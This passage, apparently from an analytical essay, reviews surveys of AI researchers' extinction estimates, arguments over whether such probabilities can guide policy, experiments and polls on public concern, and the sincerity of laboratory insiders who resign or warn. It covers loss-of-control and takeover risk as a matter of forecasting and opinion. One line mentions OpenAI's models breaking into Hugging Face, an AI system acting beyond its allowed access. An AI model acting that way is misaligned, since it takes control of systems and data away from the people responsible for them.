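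Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% in the version with no time limit, 5% in the version covering the next 100 years, and 10% in the version about people being unable to control advanced AI systems. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. On a separate question about how good or bad highly capable machines would be for humanity, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

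The 10% median is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general, which includes other causes too. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording was enough to double the typical answer.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from people who already feared doom. He noted that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will one day exist. His complaint is fair for the question that produced the 38%, but not for the wording of the three extinction questions, which make no such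 assumption and received slightly higher answers.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts got some of its money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI.

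In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people already worried about AI. But it strengthens van Erven's complaint, because a researcher who has barely considered the subject may write 5% only because zero seems too confident. Grace herself calls the answers rough guesses and says some respondents were thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

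AI Impacts in turn criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate. UCL reports 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the survey, and the responses it analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, though the FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

### How both results can be true

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century and a 95% chance that faked videos will disrupt an election within five years. AI Impacts would ask for the first probability and record 10%. UCL would ask for the one thing that worries the researcher most. The researcher would write "fake videos", because that disruption seems nearly certain and soon, and the coder would file the answer under misinformation.

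Suppose a field has 100 such people, and 45 of them give extinction a chance of 10% or more. If only three of those 45 name it as their greatest worry, the field will match both surveys fairly closely. The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern, since 86% of those who rated a list of AI dangers thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

People seldom worry in proportion to expected deaths, and many smokers worry more about money than about cancer. This weakens the objection that anyone who really believed the 10% would worry about little else, because a 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Still, a survey answer is weak evidence of conviction. A researcher who resigns over a 10% risk evidently holds the belief more firmly than one who gives the same figure in a survey and keeps working.

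The surveys also show which public figures hold views close to their colleagues'. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Hinton's lower figure puts him with a large minority of researchers. Only about one in ten researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25% or more, so Yudkowsky speaks for very few of them. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% resembles Hinton's but is more pessimistic, because it refers to everyone dying within a decade.

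Researchers agreed less about remedies. AI Impacts asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, including 5% who chose "much slower", while 38% chose a faster one and 27% the current one. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2023, a scientist could therefore have truthfully told legislators that many colleagues saw a serious risk and wanted more research on it, but not that most wanted development to stop.

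The typical researcher may not be the right person to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so their low estimates may partly reflect unfamiliarity. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to study its dangers, so high estimates among specialists could reflect self-selection. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

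### Why people signed the pause letter

Signatures can also mislead as a measure of what researchers believe. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe.

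Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but knew that its main signatories' names could give it public impact. Others hoped to prod regulators or to give companies an excuse for caution. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and believed that developers were moving too fast. A minority, including the software researcher James Koppel, feared extinction.

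The sample is small and includes only people willing to talk to students writing a class paper, so it can't show what share of the letter's tens of thousands of signatories feared extinction, but it shows that signing the letter is poor evidence of that fear. Signing the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later is better evidence, because that statement is a single sentence about extinction.

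### Whether p(doom) can guide law

Even an accurate count of researchers' estimates would not show that the estimates are any good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use them. They have no quarrel with forecasting as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and if it bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk, it has to explain where the 10% came from. They consider three ways to justify such a number:

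1. Past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class. Past extinctions of animals and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
2. A tested model. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
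3. The forecaster's record. People may trust an unexplained forecast from someone who has often been right. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

Good forecasting scores on other subjects don't help much with the third, because under common scoring rules a forecaster can exaggerate rare dangers for years and still have an excellent record. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of many disasters whose true chance is one in a million, a ten-thousandfold overstatement, and none of them happens. Each forecast adds only 0.0001 to the score (0.01 squared). Giving 60% instead of 70% to an ordinary event that then happens adds 0.07 (0.16 − 0.09), as much as 700 of those exaggerations.

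Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how widely estimates differ. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. After months of trying to persuade one another, few had changed their minds. The institute has since asked a panel of experts about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and published their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

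| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

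The 2026 estimates are more useful to a legislator than a p(doom) alone because they connect the danger to something people can observe. The same experts think the danger will be five times as likely if AI can match the best humans across cognitive and physical work by 2030. These estimates are still guesses, however, and open to the same objections.

Forecasters have a track record on short-term questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. These people were evidently able to judge the next year of progress well despite their fear of catastrophe, though predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether humanity will survive.

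Grace answers in the same FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing. A legislature that doesn't regulate AI is also acting on a guess about the future, and she would rather it used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to ask researchers what they think, but it doesn't show that their estimates are precise enough to determine how strict a law should be.

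In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from which the UCL team took its phrase, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind the estimates. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because businesses and public bodies change slowly. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, and they oppose confining powerful models to a few companies. Much of their argument depends on slow adoption. If AI systems can speed up AI research inside the laboratories, as people who expect an intelligence explosion believe, slow adoption in places such as hospitals will not delay that research.

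### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) had already made an argument that needs no exact probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, his reply to *Nature*'s editorial against the extinction warnings, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make seals fail on the space shuttle Challenger. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

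Price suggests holding a danger to the whole species to a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Under that standard, critics could set the danger aside only if they were almost certain they were right. The 2022 superforecasters were among the least worried groups, but their median estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times the aviation accident rate.

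Whether the principle can support a law depends on what the law costs. Suppose a rule that makes companies report dangerous incidents costs $1 billion and removes one hundredth of whatever extinction risk exists. If the government is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the rule must save at least 100 lives on average to be worth passing. With eight billion people alive, it would save:

- 2.4 million lives on average if the risk is 3%, the AI experts' median
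- 304,000 if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median
- 8,000 if it is 0.01%, the ceiling of LeCun's estimate
- 8 if it is one in 10 million, Price's limit

The rule is worth passing if any of the first three estimates is right, so legislators don't have to decide which one is. Price's argument is strongest here because he needs the estimates only to show that the risk isn't tiny. The last figure shows that a danger can be large enough to deserve attention but too small to justify a particular law.

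The argument doesn't work so well for drastic measures. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction but cause 20 million deaths by delaying medical advances. If the risk is 3%, the halt saves 120 million lives on average and is worth it. At 0.38%, it saves only about 15 million, fewer than the delay kills. Legislators would then have to choose between the experts' estimate and the superforecasters', and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell them which to believe. Koppel, the signatory who feared extinction, goes straight from a low threshold to a ban when he argues that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity.

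The principle also fails to justify a ban, because it applies to the ban as well. Someone could argue that a halt has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, perhaps by preventing AI from finding a medicine in time to stop a pandemic. That is ten times Price's limit, so under the principle nobody could ignore it. Building AI and halting it would both be too dangerous, and the principle gives no way to choose between them.

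Price considers the similar objection that his principle invites Pascal's mugging. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. He also asks for less than Koppel does, since he wants a leading scientific journal to stop dismissing the danger and does not propose a halt.

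Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Incident reporting and better security could meet that test, while a long halt to AI development would not. They also think restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely. But it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction well enough to justify a restriction.

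## What experiments and polls show about public concern

Governments that distrust expert estimates may still act if enough voters are worried. Many people who issue extinction warnings hope that voters will press legislators to act, while critics expect the warnings to reduce public concern about present harms. Researchers have tested the critics' expectation directly, but there is less evidence on whether the warnings lead voters to press legislators.

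### Reading about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample for gender and ideology.

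In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

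Participants in the February study rated how likely AI was to cause a given outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up likelihood and impact. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and in June they asked all three questions. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group.

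| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
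| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. A low p-value means that chance would seldom produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

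The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and the experiments found no consistent drop in concern about present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which supports the critics, but the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The larger June study found no such drop. However, only the May study included Britons, so the June result doesn't rule out that the headlines distracted some of them.

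Some readers have overstated the experiments' results in the other direction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the finding "rather definitive" and says that reading about extinction clearly increased concern about present harms, but after the adjustment only the February study supports that claim. A commenter pointed out that talk of bias could still reduce concern about extinction, even if warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about bias.

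In June, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are strange if participants took the question literally, since the end of humanity would have a greater impact than misinformation. People may choose a high number for anything that sounds serious.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or what years of such coverage would do. The warnings of 2023 may also have already changed the control group's views. The researchers didn't test ministers or the heads of foundations, who have to divide limited time and money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks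 is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

### Grants, searches and opinion pages

A legislature or a foundation could neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. Arvind Narayanan used to accept the argument that warnings of existential risk distract from present harms. In a post quoted in the LessWrong essay, he says he was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they generally won't cooperate. His admission is more credible because he still criticizes policy based on p(doom).

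The essay argues instead, without offering data, that complaints about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that they are slow to listen to people who warn of extinction.

Funding is easier to check than influence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings of spring 2023.

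The growth in searches for AI ethics that Swoboda and colleagues cite is harder to interpret, because interest in AI as a whole was rising too. The 2023 analysis behind this claim used a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that general rise for 14 search topics. It found no clear effect on ten of them. Interest in extinction was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, fewer for copyright, and very slightly fewer for AI ethics. These estimates are reliable only if no outside event affected both searches about extinction and searches for the other topics, which is hard to believe of 2023.

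Officials addressed both present harms and extinction risks. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on subjects including deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That is a reasonable division of work, but ministers still spent most of their discussions of risk on the subjects the critics complain about.

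Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched for opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers between January 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics read and classified them. They found that 31 focused on short-term risks, 11 focused on long-term risks, including extinction, and 32 made no argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, articles about short-term risk increased much more than articles about long-term risk.

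Few people in Sweden were warning of extinction. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and no computer scientist, politician or campaigning organisation wrote any. Politicians seldom wrote about present harms either, but it would be hard to blame extinction warnings for that, because nine of their articles dealt with no risk at all and three with short-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one with a title to the effect that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so her colleagues classified those two.

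These indicators all end in 2023, before states passed laws on frontier AI. Counting the 2025 and 2026 bills and grants on present harms would be a tougher test, because legislators had spent considerable time on catastrophic risk by then.

### Which messages people choose

People can worry about extinction without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

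Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups in the sample, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The group suggests three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential processes grow, and respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. Evidence from other fields supports each reason, but the group acknowledges that nobody has shown that they apply to warnings about AI. The group also notes that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, apart from a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old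 who had been using a chatbot.

The test ranks messages by preference but doesn't measure how many people each would persuade. Extinction could come last and still work nearly as well as the best of the six themes, for example, if it got 25 of every 100 people to sign a petition and the best theme got 30. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour and didn't have to sign anything. The group's focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme in particular. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

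Trippenbach and his colleagues work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand regulation, and Seismic's earlier research had already suggested jobs and relationships as themes. But they also say that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

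The group advises campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. It admits that the pressure might produce only small measures, such as age limits on chatbots. Nate Soares would call it evasive for a campaigner who fears extinction to talk about jobs. The plan answers this objection only if campaigners also mention their fear of extinction, and the group does want them to link it to the more immediate concerns.

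The results may also be out of date, since the message test took place nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and the group argues that this was because many viewers remembered bombed cities. If so, warnings about losing control of AI could become more effective once people have an example to picture.

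### An evening at Harvard

Karnofsky wanted people to hear the danger explained at length, and an event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of the effect this can have. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of the physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin compared anonymous answers from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

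About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing. The experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, so it is unsurprising that an hour of them had less effect.

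The audience was very unusual, since 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction before the talk. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. The question about probability also told people to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who was also one of the two people reporting the results. No one asked the audience a month later what they still believed or whether they had written to anyone.

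### Polls before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than any lecture could. If it changed public opinion, polls from late September 2026 should differ from earlier ones. Pollsters had asked Americans all year about how fast AI is developing. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers a January poll of registered voters, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February poll of adults, and YouGov (2026) asked in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

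| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

The figures show no jump in September, though differences between the questions could hide a small one. Fox, for instance, asked about the use of AI, and Pew let people answer that they weren't sure. But a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast long before Coxon resigned.

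Quinnipiac University asked the same question in two polls, which gives a better comparison. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A second poll with the same title, published on 30 September, put the share at 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. However, someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

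Concern that AI could end humanity has grown among American liberals since 2023, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who are concerned has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it was 45% in 2023 and is now 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

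This is the best evidence so far of the partisan sorting that Critch and Krueger feared. It is only partial, because conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023 and haven't turned against the idea. The warnings may not have caused the gap. Liberals might have become more worried because they distrust President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

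### Agreeing, ranking and voting

In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many who say they fear for human survival may therefore be thinking more of terrorists or armies than of machines that escape control.

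Support for regulation is also very broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This means more than agreeing that AI is risky, because the question mentioned a drawback. Far fewer people want development to stop. Given four options, 30% chose halting powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of the public therefore agrees with researchers who call for strict safety rules, but not with those who want an immediate halt.

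Wide agreement that an issue is important is weak evidence that people give it priority over others. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Respondents to such a poll can call every issue important, but a government with limited legislative time has to choose among them.

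People express much less concern about AI when they have to rank it against other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. AI may have moved up such lists since then, particularly in the United States, where data centres became a prominent issue before the midterm elections of November 2026. But voters may oppose data centres because of electricity bills, so politicians who win their votes can't infer that these voters are worried about extinction.

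Votes are the hardest kind of support to win, partly because voters don't know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a district and 640 think AI is moving too fast, but only 30 would switch candidates over it. If 15 switch each way, the result stays the same, but if all 30 leave one candidate for the other, the margin changes by 60 votes, which could decide a close race. A candidate therefore gains little from the 640 until some of them can tell the parties apart on AI and care enough to switch.

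## What speaking out costs and whether the warnings are sincere

Voters and legislators who hear that AI could kill everyone can rarely check the claim, so they have to judge whether the speaker means it. Some critics call the warnings marketing and point out that many speakers profit from them. One way to test this suspicion is to look at what a speaker gave up to speak out.

### What a costly signal can show

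A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would not accept the loss it involves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to governments, whose pledges are credible if breaking them would cause them political, reputational or financial harm. A researcher who gives up money to speak bears the loss immediately. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for. By that standard, a signature is weak evidence of sincerity, because people can usually sign a statement without giving anything up.

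Suppose 100 laboratory employees issue warnings, 50 sincerely and 50 for publicity. If 20 of the sincere employees would give up $2 million to speak, but only one of the others would, then 20 of the 21 who give up the money are sincere, or 95%. Of the 79 who don't, 30 are sincere, or 38%. Giving up the money raises a listener's confidence in an employee's sincerity from 50% to 95%, but keeping it lowers that confidence only to 38%, because most sincere employees keep it too.

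Sincere people can still be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May. AI researchers have worked with systems that outsiders haven't seen, so if a sincere researcher reports that a model failed a safety test, it probably did. But a forecast of human extinction rests mostly on arguments, and the researcher's sacrifice doesn't make those arguments stronger.

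Speaking out can also involve less sacrifice than it seems to, since a resignation may bring fame, job offers and the admiration of friends. Bagiński and Buteau want the AI safety community to praise employees who criticise the AI race while working at a laboratory. This praise might encourage more employees to speak out, but doing so would then be weaker evidence that they are sincere.

### Hinton leaves Google

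Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, after ten years at the company. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his remarks affected Google, and added that it had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He has not said publicly how much money he gave up by leaving, but the amount was probably small for him. He was close to retirement, and he and two of his students had sold a start-up to Google for $44 million in 2013.

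Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is better evidence of independence, because it left him with no employer to protect. He also told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, which few eminent scientists would say lightly.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their equity, including vested equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement OpenAI gave them, reported in Vox that it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

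Kokotajlo refused to sign the new agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had at most about $350,000 without it. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he was not free to reveal everything.

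After Vox published its report in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have risked the money but not lost it. This hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, because that evidence depends on what he expected when he refused.

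The agreements also make earlier silence hard to interpret. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In June he signed a public letter about the risks. The number of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May is a poor guide to how many were worried, because staff could lose so much by complaining.

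### Coxon leaves before his equity vests

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post in September 2026 that the fear inside the laboratories was not a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Axios presumes that most had worked long enough to keep their shares.

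Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, and its value is not public, so his sacrifice is hard to compare with Kokotajlo's. But he could have worked two more months, kept the shares and published the same post, as someone who cared only about money would have done.

Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his former employer. His post could have benefited him if frightening publicity makes AI companies more valuable, as some critics believe, but it would probably have cost him money if it led to a pause in AI development. Anyone who thinks he posted for financial gain must therefore assume he expected the post to make AI companies more valuable, even though he was publicly warning about the industry.

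### People who warn and keep building

TIME reported in May 2023 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. None of them stopped building AI. They gave up little by signing, and their signatures don't show whether they believed the statement.

Altman's finances show how hard it is to measure an executive's interest. According to Fortune (2026), he owns no equity in OpenAI and earned a salary of $76,001 in 2024. Owning no shares removes one motive for exaggerating the power of AI, but others remain. He has a net worth of $3.1 billion, partly from investments in other companies, and running OpenAI gives him influence that few people would willingly give up.

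Evan Hubinger has also stayed in his job at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied to Coxon's post by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Such a public remark from a senior employee is awkward for a company, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a general statement that AI is dangerous. But Anthropic, which has long presented itself as more worried than its rivals, didn't visibly punish him.

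People can sincerely fear extinction and still build AI if they think less careful people would otherwise build it. Someone who wants wealth or power would also keep building it, and could give the same explanation. A listener therefore learns little about a person's sincerity from the decision to keep building, and needs to see what the person does when safety and self-interest conflict.

The investor Azeem Azhar proposed such a test for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his view that an intellectually honest company would list the danger of extinction in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Because investors can sue over misleading filings, companies have a reason to take the filings seriously, but they also list many remote dangers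 to protect themselves. Leaving extinction out would therefore count more against Anthropic's sincerity than including it would count in its favor.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier laboratories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer still employed at one of the companies. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

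The signers listed risks from greater inequality to loss of control that might end in human extinction. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, because the companies knew a great deal that they didn't have to share. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

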